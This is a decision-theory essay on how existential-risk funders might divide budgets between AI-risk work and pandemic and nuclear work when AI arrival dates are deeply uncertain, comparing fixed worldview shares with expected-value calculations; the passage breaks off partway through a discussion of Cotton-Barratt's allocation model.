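# Deep Uncertainty About AI Arrival Dates and the Case for Splitting Existential-Risk Budgets

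## The decision, the dates and the two kinds of uncertainty

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Funders who try to reduce such risks usually consider several, including advanced AI that escapes human control, pandemics (especially engineered ones) and nuclear war. How they should divide their money depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, though writers set the threshold differently. Beliefs about when it will arrive are called AI timelines. They differ by decades, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this uncertainty, says there is too little evidence to estimate the date precisely.

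The dispute is about what a funder should do next. One side holds that the forecasts are too unreliable to use in a calculation, so the funder should give each timeline view its own share of the budget, as insurance against trusting the wrong model. Critics reply that a single calculation should include the uncertainty, however severe it is. Some would use one broad probability distribution, while others prefer a range of probabilities and a rule for acting on it.

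### Why an AI date matters to work on other risks

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war is just under 10 per cent over ten years and about 33 per cent over forty. Suppose transformative AI changes the world so much that today's arms-control work matters little after it arrives. A funder who expects this in ten years is protecting against the 10 per cent risk, and a funder who expects it in forty is protecting against the 33 per cent risk. This reasoning appears in a discussion of *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, where a participant who had compared AI work with alternative foods for a nuclear catastrophe reported looking only about twenty years ahead, partly because early AI would leave fewer years of nuclear threat.

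*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to treat the arrival of AI as the cut-off, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds. The paper argues that after that event, either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence with acceptable goals could remove the remaining dangers. The nuclear risk stops accumulating in both cases.

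This argument is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Pandemics fit it only in part. The same paper counts natural pandemics as a state risk but synthetic biology as a step risk, where the danger comes with the technology, and AI may bring that technology sooner. In the discussion beneath *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, one participant gives the example of making the ingredients of biological weapons harder to buy. That is fairly worthwhile while attackers are held back mainly by lack of knowledge, and much more so if AI supplies the knowledge. The essay adds that the AI transition may be long and uneven, which would leave other projects time to produce results. So an early date probably lowers the value of work on pandemics and nuclear war, though nowhere near to zero, and the size of the drop is hard to estimate.

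For AI-risk work, the effect is the opposite. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that safety research on present machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant to transformative AI if that AI comes soon. If it comes late, many more people will probably have worked on the problem, so this year's grant will have counted for less. Leverage is the usual term for how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct.

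### One budget, two options

Suppose a funder divides one budget between work on AI risk (A) and work on other existential risks, namely pandemics and nuclear war (B). The table shows how much good each does per unit of budget.

| | Transformative AI comes early | Transformative AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI-risk work | 10 | 3 |
| B: other existential-risk work | 2 | 8 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. The unit is arbitrary and could stand for some fixed reduction in existential risk. "Early" and "late" mean before and after a cut-off date the funder chooses, which reduces a range of possible years to two cases. Unless stated otherwise, returns are proportional to spending, so the last million does as much good as the first. A funder who puts a share *x* of the budget into A therefore gets 2 + 8*x* if AI comes early and 8 − 5*x* if it comes late. An even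 split yields 6 in the early case and 5.5 in the late one.

To go further, the funder needs a credence that AI will arrive early, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The funder's best guess is 0.5. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, and B's is 5. But the funder does not much trust the 0.5. After looking at the forecasts, the funder thinks anything from 0.2 to 0.7 is defensible, and at 0.2 B is the better option, with an expected value of 6.8 compared with 4.4 for A.

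An integrated decision rule uses all the beliefs and payoffs together to allocate the whole budget. The best-known such rule is "Choose whatever has the highest expected value." A bucket, by contrast, is a part of the budget that the funder reserves for one view and spends by that view's standard. In the example, money in the early-arrival bucket goes to A, since 10 is more than 2, and money in the late-arrival bucket goes to B, since 8 is more than 3. The table doesn't determine how large each bucket should be. A fixed share is a bucket whose size the funder sets in advance, without deriving it from a joint comparison of all the options.

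Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a well-known precedent for dividing money this way. The grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy, spreads its advice and grants over several "worldviews", or bundles of moral and factual assumptions, because it doubts that one scale could compare them all. One of its four worldviews covers global catastrophic risks as a group. A separate bucket for each AI timeline would therefore divide the money more finely than the published scheme does, and the buckets would differ mostly in their factual assumptions.

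Both methods can produce a divided budget, but they differ in how they set the proportions. A funder who maximises expected value will also spread money across fields if the best opportunities in each run out quickly.

### Risk, uncertainty and doubt about models

The 0.5 is shaky, and the vocabulary for discussing how much that should matter goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who was trying to explain why profit survives in competitive markets. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but with records of thousands of houses it can turn fire into a predictable cost. Knight even held that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty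 at all.

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* classifies probabilities by how we arrive at them. We can work out the odds on a die by reasoning about the die, and the odds of a house fire by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to form an estimate. Knight allowed that these cases shade into one another, because nothing is entirely unique. Still, the arrival of transformative AI is much closer to the manufacturer's case than to the other two. Even a very loose comparison class, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, has only two members.

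Knight insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability for such an event, then judges how far to trust it, and that both judgements affect what the manufacturer does. He also thought that the distinction between risk and uncertainty doesn't affect conduct when a decision concerns one isolated case. He doubted that an intelligent person facing calculable odds would treat any case as wholly isolated, except a decision that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. Existential risk fits that exception fairly well. So the arrival date can fairly be called a case of Knightian uncertainty, but on Knight's own account that alone gives a funder no reason to stop calculating.

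Deep uncertainty is a later and wider term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND of policies with effects decades ahead, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the conceptual models that describe the main forces shaping the future
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
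- the value to place on different outcomes

Disagreement alone is enough for deep uncertainty under this definition. Suppose a foundation has two board members, one sure that the probability of early AI is 0.2 and the other sure that it is 0.7. Neither feels any doubt, yet the foundation faces deep uncertainty because it has to act as one body. The AI case easily meets the first two conditions. Some forecasters extrapolate from the computing power that AI systems use, others poll experts, and their results disagree. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* warns that "predict-then-act" planning leads to overconfidence in such conditions.

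Model uncertainty, the narrower kind, is doubt about whether the model that produced a probability is the right one. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count uncertainty about a model's structure, and disagreement among experts over probabilities, among the uncertainties that probabilities cannot treat. As a general claim this seems too strong. Suppose one forecasting model gives early AI a probability of 0.2 and a rival gives it 0.7. A funder who puts a weight of 0.4 on the first model and 0.6 on the second gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, which is 0.5, the best guess in the example. But the sum leaves out the possibility that both models are wrong in a way nobody has thought of, and the funder may have little faith in the weights. Much of the dispute is about whether these remaining doubts should change the decision.

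### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do act as though it should. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gave the now-standard demonstration. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The player first chooses between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
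|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The remaining 60 balls are black or yellow. People very often choose bet I over II and bet IV over III. The appeal is that bet I has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning and bet IV exactly 2/3, whereas the chance for bet II could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and for bet III anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

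Yet no single set of probabilities fits both answers. Call the probabilities of the three colours *r*, *b* and *y*. There are only two prizes, so a player who maximises expected value takes the bet with the better chance of $100. Preferring I to II then means *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring IV to III means *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, and taking *y* from both sides leaves *b* greater than *r*. A suspicion that black balls are scarce cannot explain both answers either, because it would make III a better bet than IV.

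The answers violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount in some event (here, drawing a yellow ball), that amount should not affect the choice between them. The principle is one of a set of axioms, and Savage had proved that anyone whose choices obey them all acts as if they assign a definite probability to every event. The answers also conflict with the view of Knight, who thought that a man forced to bet on an urn of red and black balls in unknown numbers would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

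Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally. He put such choices to people and let them reconsider once they had seen that their answers conflicted with the axioms. Some, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, stayed with the axioms. Others kept their original answers, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. So the pattern is more than a slip of attention, though it isn't necessarily rational just because clever people persist in it.

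Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what troubles people about bets II and III. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information behind a probability, and on whether the sources agree. A preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion. More information does not always reduce ambiguity, which can be high when evidence is plentiful but conflicting. Ellsberg expected the results of research and development to look ambiguous in this sense, and the date of transformative AI is a clear case.

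The urn's terms cap the probability of black at 2/3. Nobody sets such limits for AI, so the range of 0.2 to 0.7 is itself a judgement, and another careful funder might make it wider. Philosophers call a belief with a range like this an imprecise credence, and the set of probability distributions that represents it a credal set. The funder also has no equivalent of the red balls, whose probability is known. The payoffs of A and B both depend on the same unknown date, so a dislike of unknown odds does not clearly favour either one. Given the payoffs in the table, a best guess of 0.5 and a defensible range of 0.2 to 0.7, what share of the budget should go to A?

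## The case for fixed shares as insurance against mistaken forecasts

A funder who trusts the 0.5 gives the whole budget to A, because 6.5 is more than 5. Supporters of fixed shares think this puts far too much weight on one shaky number. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any credence about when transformative AI will arrive rests on forecasting models that nobody has been able to test properly.
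2. A funder who maximises expected value sends the whole budget wherever that credence points, so a small error can redirect all the money.
3. A divided budget limits the loss, whichever model turns out to be wrong.
4. The funder should therefore give each credible timeline view a share of the budget, and set the shares in advance.

The argument for giving each possible AI arrival date its own share of the budget extends work that was mostly about other questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defended dividing money between worldviews that differ about animals, the distant future and how to weigh evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the probabilities that people attach to human extinction from AI.

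### What a split costs and what it buys

Let *p* be the credence that AI comes early. In the running example, A's expected value is 3 + 7*p* and B's is 8 − 6*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 0.385. A funder therefore puts everything into A at a credence of 0.39 and everything into B at 0.38. It is hard to believe that any forecast of AI is precise enough to separate those two credences, and the break-even point lies well inside the range of 0.2 to 0.7 that the funder considers defensible.

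If all the money goes to A and AI comes late, the funder achieves 3 when 8 was possible. If it all goes to B and AI comes early, the funder achieves 2 when 10 was possible. With half in each, the shortfall is 4 if AI comes early and 2.5 if it comes late. At the best guess, the split has an expected value of 5.75, compared with 6.5 for A alone, and the difference of 0.75 is the insurance premium.

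A small forecasting error can send the whole budget to the wrong option, but the loss is small because A and B are almost equally good near the break-even point. If the right credence is 0.37 and the funder uses 0.40, the loss in expected value is only about 0.2. If the right credence is 0.2 and the funder uses 0.5, the loss is 2.4. The premium is therefore justified only if large errors are fairly likely.

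A homeowner buys fire insurance, even at slightly unfair odds, because losing the house would hurt far more than paying the premiums. Karnofsky did not think this reason for limiting losses applied to philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), the original statement of Open Philanthropy's approach, he wrote that the organisation aimed to be risk neutral and would accept the chance of achieving very little, because doing no good carries no special penalty like an investor's bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving still draws the same contrast with investors.

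The same arithmetic applies to existential risk. An even chance of cutting the risk by 10 units or by 3 lowers the overall probability of catastrophe as much as a certain cut of 6.5. A funder who cares only about humanity's odds of survival therefore has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in exchange for a more certain one. The case for splitting the budget must instead rest on doubt about the 0.5 probability.

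### How much distrust the probabilities deserve

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. They think none works for extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class, as Knight's fire insurer does. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

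A forecaster can also derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimates.

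The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which a forecaster might back with a good track record. In late 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had AI experts and skilled forecasters spend months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while half of the skilled forecasters put it at 0.38 per cent or less. Their past accuracy can't show who is right, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. The usual scoring rules also barely penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better.

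Much of this does not apply to arrival dates. A funder wondering whether the chance of early AI is 0.2 or 0.7 is not dealing with a rare event, so the problem with scoring rules mostly disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how people define milestones. In 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus showed a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by results in graduate-level exams. A funder needs a definition closer to whatever would change the value of the grants, and that kind of milestone is harder to forecast and check. The complaint about brain comparisons also applies to dates, because forecasters often start by estimating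 how much computation AI needs, then estimate when it will have that much. So the claim that nobody has tested the models properly still holds for dates, in a weaker form.

Narayanan and Kapoor also confine their conclusion to public policy. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a guess is not good enough. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a foundation choosing between grants is a private decision-maker. For governments, they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates, which is different from dividing a budget between the estimates.

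A broader reply is that anyone who has to act must make an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast, and leaving out the number doesn't make it more reliable. People also interpret words such as "negligible" or "unlikely" very differently. If they state numbers, they can see how far apart they are and what evidence would change each person's estimate.

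Numerical forecasts also let people follow a changing situation. In December 2021 Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while press commentary in the same weeks was divided. The invasion began on 24 February. One success over ten weeks is weak evidence about forecasts that run for decades, but it shows why it is useful to have a number that people can update.

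The same reply applies to fixed shares. A funder who declines to give probabilities but splits the budget 50:50 has still judged how seriously to take each date. Someone could fairly ask why the split isn't 80:20.

### Correcting a noisy estimate

If the funder accepts that the estimates are noisy but still picks the option with the highest one, it will on average overestimate that option, even if each estimate alone is as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of one, then picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 0.85 standard deviations too high.

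The analyst is more likely to pick an option whose error happened to be positive, even though no single estimate is at fault. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, and Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations when there are thirty. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in 2007.

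As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the naive estimate of what the chosen option will achieve is too optimistic. This does not necessarily mean that maximising leads to a bad choice. In the three-option example, every option is equally good, so the analyst ends up disappointed without having chosen badly. Bad choices become likely when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the option that people understand least can be overestimated the most.

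Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He compared a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would sensibly prefer the second, but a funder who ranks options only by their estimates would have to prefer the first.

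The remedy is to start from a prior, a view of what such options usually achieve, and to move each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, did this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

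Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the equivalent formula for charity estimates. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, the corrected value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the funder thinks existential-risk work typically achieves 4 units, with a standard deviation of 1. A's estimate is 6.5, with an error standard deviation of 2, and B's is 5, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The weight on A's estimate is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so A falls to 4.5. The weight on B's is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so B falls to 4.8.

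The correction has reversed the ranking, so the whole budget now goes to B. The funder has accounted for the noise without reserving anything for A. This is the main objection to treating the optimizer's curse as a reason for buckets.

The funder's problem differs from the textbook one in that both estimates depend on the same doubtful number, the credence in early arrival. Adding 0.1 to that credence raises A by 0.7 and lowers B by 0.6. It therefore makes more sense to correct the credence itself, by moving a new model's figure towards the funder's earlier credence.

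The remedy is weak because somebody has to choose the prior. In a comment on GiveWell's 2011 essay, David Barry corrected a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved for charities treating a parasitic disease. He got about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of such charities span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they span a tenfold range. A prior for AI dates is at least as open to dispute, since it needs the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor think is missing.

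Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely make the adjustment by formula and have to rely heavily on intuition. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Karnofsky might be confusing the question of whether to maximise expected value with the question of how to calculate it. Karnofsky agreed that he was not arguing against maximising expected value.

Amodei took a middle position, arguing that expected value might be the right goal but was often a poor working method, because the calculations are too hard to get right and rules of thumb tend to be more reliable. A fixed budget share could be such a rule of thumb. Its defenders would then have to show that it does better than a careful calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect that evidence for AI arrival dates in time to use it.

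### Limiting the influence of one argument

Three years later, Karnofsky went further in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, fills in a best guess for every quantity and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusion from each by how robust that perspective seems. By "robust" he meant roughly that the person would still hold the view after learning more.

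Cluster thinking "sandboxes" an uncertain perspective by limiting how much it can influence the decision. If someone argues on weak evidence that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another, the argument gets no more weight than if the claimed ratio were ten. Karnofsky favoured this mainly because a single bad number can ruin a long calculation. His example was the economist Robin Hanson's defence of paying to have one's body frozen after death, which listed ten conditions and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the true probability of just one of them is one in 100,000, or if the list omits an equally unlikely condition, the conclusion fails.

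Karnofsky also objected to treating all probabilities alike. An ordinary calculation treats a 50 per cent chance that a coin lands heads the same as a 50 per cent chance that a project fails for some unforeseen reason. GiveWell's companion page, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, calls it unsatisfactory to adjust the less certain figure for doubt and then use it as normal, arguing that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning.

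This is probably the published argument closest to the premise about untested models, but it does not justify fixed shares. Sandboxing limits how much one line of argument can affect a decision, and that decision may well be to give everything to one option. In Karnofsky's example, the cluster thinker chooses between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards space colonisation, and picks the vaccine charity.

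The limit also matters most when someone claims an enormous advantage for one cause. In the funder's table, the largest ratio between A and B is five to one, so the limit would have little effect. Karnofsky also did not regard cluster thinking as the ideal. He thought a proper formal combination of several models would tend to limit the influence of the most uncertain ones, which suggests that a single calculation, done well, could serve the same purpose.

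By 2016 Karnofsky was applying these doubts to whole budgets. He accepted that Open Philanthropy could put probabilities on its uncertainties and compute an expected value for each broad approach. But most of the inputs "would be very poorly grounded and non-robust", and he did not know how much weight such a calculation deserved. He was also unsure about his basic way of modelling expected value. For these reasons, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value, even where a literal calculation would put one of them thousands of times ahead.

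If two options are comparable, splitting a budget between them loses little, but it also gains little unless returns diminish as spending in one field grows. Karnofsky's case for diversification relied on diminishing returns as well as on uncertainty. He offered no formula for the shares and said they need not be equal. He thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

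Alexander Berger, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described the same reluctance more informally in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. He said the internal logic of a cause can be compelling but also "a little bit totalizing". A funder who assigns probabilities to rival views about whether chickens matter, then calculates expected value from them, will probably spend either the whole budget on chickens or none of it. Berger thought a funder should be able to make part of such a bet without making all of it.

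The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that going to 0 or 100 per cent on guesswork seems plainly wrong, but said a rigorous justification for this had proved hard to find. Berger answered that he didn't trust philosophy quite enough to consider the gap a devastating objection. Plenty of people share the intuition, and it deserves some weight. But Berger's example was a disagreement about whose suffering counts, which may be much of the reason the intuition seems so strong.

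### Disagreements about values and disagreements about dates

Coefficient Giving now says that its most compelling argument for dividing money comes from moral philosophy. People who disagree about what matters may have no neutral way to decide who is right and no common unit for comparing their views. More information will not settle such a disagreement, because "values aren't empirical facts". So the grantmaker allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

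In 2018 Open Philanthropy used chickens to illustrate the lack of a common unit. Suppose a funder gives 10 per cent credence to the view that a chicken's life counts for 1 per cent of a human's, and 90 per cent to the view that it counts for nothing. If the funder holds the value of a human life fixed, a chicken's life has an expected value of 0.1 per cent of a human's. Helping chickens is so cheap that this justifies spending a great deal of money on them. If the funder instead holds the value of a chicken's life fixed, a human life is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, so the funder gives everything to helping people. The same credences lead to opposite decisions depending on the unit, and nothing in the problem shows which unit to use.

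Disagreement about arrival dates does not cause this trouble. People who expect AI early and people who expect it late can share the same goal of lowering the chance of catastrophe. Changing the unit of risk reduction multiplies every figure in the table by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between A and B. They will also eventually learn when AI arrives, and evidence can narrow their disagreement before then. They therefore have good reason to compare evidence, whereas people with different values may have no further information to offer each other.

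Open Philanthropy made this distinction itself in 2018, when it asked whether to treat its worldviews as separate agents with different goals or as different empirical beliefs to which it could assign probabilities in an expected-value calculation. It counted uncertainty about whether animals are conscious at all as empirical and considered it suitable for the ordinary calculation. If that calculation can handle uncertainty about animal consciousness, it can surely handle uncertainty about when a technology will arrive.

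Open Philanthropy had other objections to a common metric, and some apply to AI arrival dates better than others. The most promising concerns method. Some people reject speculative estimates as a basis for radical conclusions, and Open Philanthropy thought that weighing their scepticism inside another speculative estimate would beg the question. Similarly, a person may expect AI to arrive late mainly because they distrust the extrapolation of trends in computing power. They may object when a funder converts that distrust into a probability and averages it with the output of the model they reject.

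This complaint is fair, and it may be the best reason to doubt that a single calculation can be neutral between timeline views. But people who disagree about method are still making rival predictions about the same date. A method that keeps predicting AI progress badly no longer deserves a share of the budget, and it is hard to think of a similar test for a moral view.

Open Philanthropy also had practical worries about concentrating its giving in one field. A grantmaker that works in several fields keeps staff who can expand its work in any of them if its views change, learns lessons in one field that apply in others, and is useful to more donors. These benefits apply to AI and pandemics as much as to chickens and malaria. A funder can estimate them, however roughly, and add them to the value of keeping some money in B. On the example's figures, they would have to be worth more than 0.75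 for an even split to beat putting everything in A.

The remaining objection was about exceptional opportunities. Open Philanthropy imagined a chance to help people that was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as its usual options for people, but less than half as cost-effective, on its estimates, as reforming chicken farms. It felt strongly that it should still take the chance. When the uncertainty is about AI dates, a grant 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual pandemic work would easily beat A in the ordinary calculation, so the funder would need no special rule to protect that grant.

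Even when the uncertainty was about values, Open Philanthropy used an equal division between two worldviews only as a starting point, calling it "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty." It wanted to adjust the shares for each worldview's credibility and for how much was at stake if that worldview was true. It might also allow for deals the worldviews would make with one another if they were separate agents.

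For AI dates, each of these improvements moves the funder back towards a joint calculation. If credence sets the shares, the budget again depends on an untested probability. Proportional shares do limit the damage, since an error of 0.1 in that probability moves a tenth of the budget rather than all of it. But a funder who also adjusts for the stakes is combining probabilities with payoffs, which the buckets were supposed to avoid.

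Deals between the buckets have a similar effect. The managers of the early-arrival bucket could borrow from the late-arrival bucket and repay the loan with interest if AI has not arrived by an agreed year. Both sets of managers would expect to gain, because money after that year is worth little for early-arrival work and a lot for late-arrival work. The interest rate would depend on how likely each set of managers thought early arrival was, and the shares would no longer be fixed.

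Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan put AI risk and pandemic preparedness in the same funding bucket, as work on humanity's long-term future. A grant for either would have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar that bucket would otherwise spend.

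## The case for one broad probability distribution and expected value

Supporters of a single calculation can accept most of the complaints about AI forecasts. They think a funder who distrusts a forecast should spread probability over more dates and then calculate expected value as before. For example, if a funder who was certain of early AI gives 40 per cent weight to a sceptical model's estimate of 0.2, their credence in early AI drops from 1 to 0.68. The funder still picks the option with the highest expected value.

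In the running example, that still means giving the whole budget to A at the best guess of 0.5. An even split loses 0.75, about 12 per cent of what the funder could have achieved, and a funder who maximises expected value sees no reason to accept that loss. Supporters of this view still have to explain why the allocation should depend so heavily on such a doubtful number.

### Doubt about a probability in a single choice

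Suppose the funder has two forecasting models and trusts them equally. One gives early AI a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.7. A's expected value is 4.4 if the first model is right and 7.9 if the second is, which averages 6.15. B's is 6.8 if the first is right and 3.8 if the second is, which averages 5.3. Another funder, who has one model and fully trusts its figure of 0.45, also gets 6.15 for A and 5.3 for B. Both should choose A, even though the first funder is much less sure of the probability.

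The results match because the expected value is *p* times the payoff if AI comes early plus (1 − *p*) times the payoff if it comes late, and both payoffs are fixed once the funder has decided how to spend the money. Averaging the results over several values of *p* therefore gives the same answer as using the average *p*. Knight treated trust in an estimate as a separate influence on conduct, but here its only role is to set the weights on the models.

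The funder can also include the possibility that both models are wrong. Suppose the funder gives each model a weight of 0.4 and keeps 0.2 for explanations nobody has thought of. The two models contribute 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.36. The unknown explanations can add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the total lies between 0.36 and 0.56. Most of that range is above the break-even credence of about 0.38 and favours A, but the bottom of it favours B. The method limits how much unknown explanations can affect the total, but the decision can still depend on a figure for which the funder has no evidence.

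Averaging also needs more care when a risk repeats. If the funder thinks the annual chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the average is 1 per cent a year. A steady 1 per cent would give a 33 per cent chance of war over forty years, but the funder's forty-year chance is only about 29 per cent, because each peaceful year makes the lower rate more likely. A funder estimating B's payoffs should therefore average the forty-year figures, not the annual ones. AI arrives only once, so the simple average is fine for *p*.

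### What better information is worth

The two funders both act on 0.45, but they should pay different amounts to learn more. Suppose research could show the first funder which model is right before any money is spent. If the probability is 0.2, the funder chooses B and gets 6.8. If it is 0.7, the funder chooses A and gets 7.9. The average is 7.35, compared with 6.15 without the research. The second funder, who already knows that the probability is 0.45, would gain nothing.

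If returns are proportional to spending, the first funder could spend up to about 16 per cent of the budget on such research and still come out ahead. This is an upper limit, because no real study will reveal the true figure. The research also has value only if it could change the funder's choice. If the two models gave 0.4 and 0.5, A would be the better choice under both, so finding out which model was right would have no value to this funder.

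If AI comes early, money that reaches A late because a funder waited for better information will do less good. If the delay does no other harm and reveals which model is right, waiting is worthwhile as long as A still achieves at least 6.6 in the early case, instead of 10. However, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events themselves arrive, when only hasty responses are possible. A funder who waits for a clear answer may therefore make A less effective and learn very little.

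### How expected value can divide a budget

The example so far assumes that returns are proportional to spending, which is why the whole budget goes to one option. In most fields, returns diminish because the best grants run out. Suppose instead that returns rise with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget does half as much good as the whole. The figures in the original table now show what each option would achieve with the whole budget.

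If A's expected value at full funding is *a*, B's is *b*, and A receives a share *x* of the budget, the total expected value is *a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*). The funder should move money between them until the last pound does as much good in A as in B, which happens when *x* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). At a credence of 0.5, *a* is 6.5 and *b* is 5, so A gets 42.25/67.25, or 63 per cent.

| Credence in early AI | A's best share, proportional returns | A's best share, square-root returns | Cost of an even split, proportional returns | Cost of an even split, square-root returns |
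|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 63% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 81% | 26% | 6% |

The losses are percentages of the best achievable expected value. With square-root returns, the budget shifts gradually around the break-even point instead of switching from one option to the other. Raising the credence from 0.38 to 0.39 moves only about 1 per cent of the money. This answers much of the worry about fragile forecasts without requiring the funder to reserve money for either view.

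The last column also lends some support to fixed shares. Between 0.2 and 0.7, an even split loses at most 6 per cent, so a funder who finds the calculation tedious could reasonably use 50:50 as a shortcut. But this depends on how returns diminish. If returns are nearly proportional to spending, an even split can lose a quarter of the achievable good.

### Allocating work between early and late AI

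More than a decade ago, researchers were already using diminishing returns to divide effort between possible AI arrival dates. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in twenty to seventy years. Almost everyone then thought AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period. Cotton-Barratt argued that the earlier period might still deserve more attention, because far fewer people would have time to work on it.

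He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the safety problem is. Its difficulty might lie anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra researcher-year therefore helps ten times as much on a problem that will receive 10 in total as on one that will receive 100.

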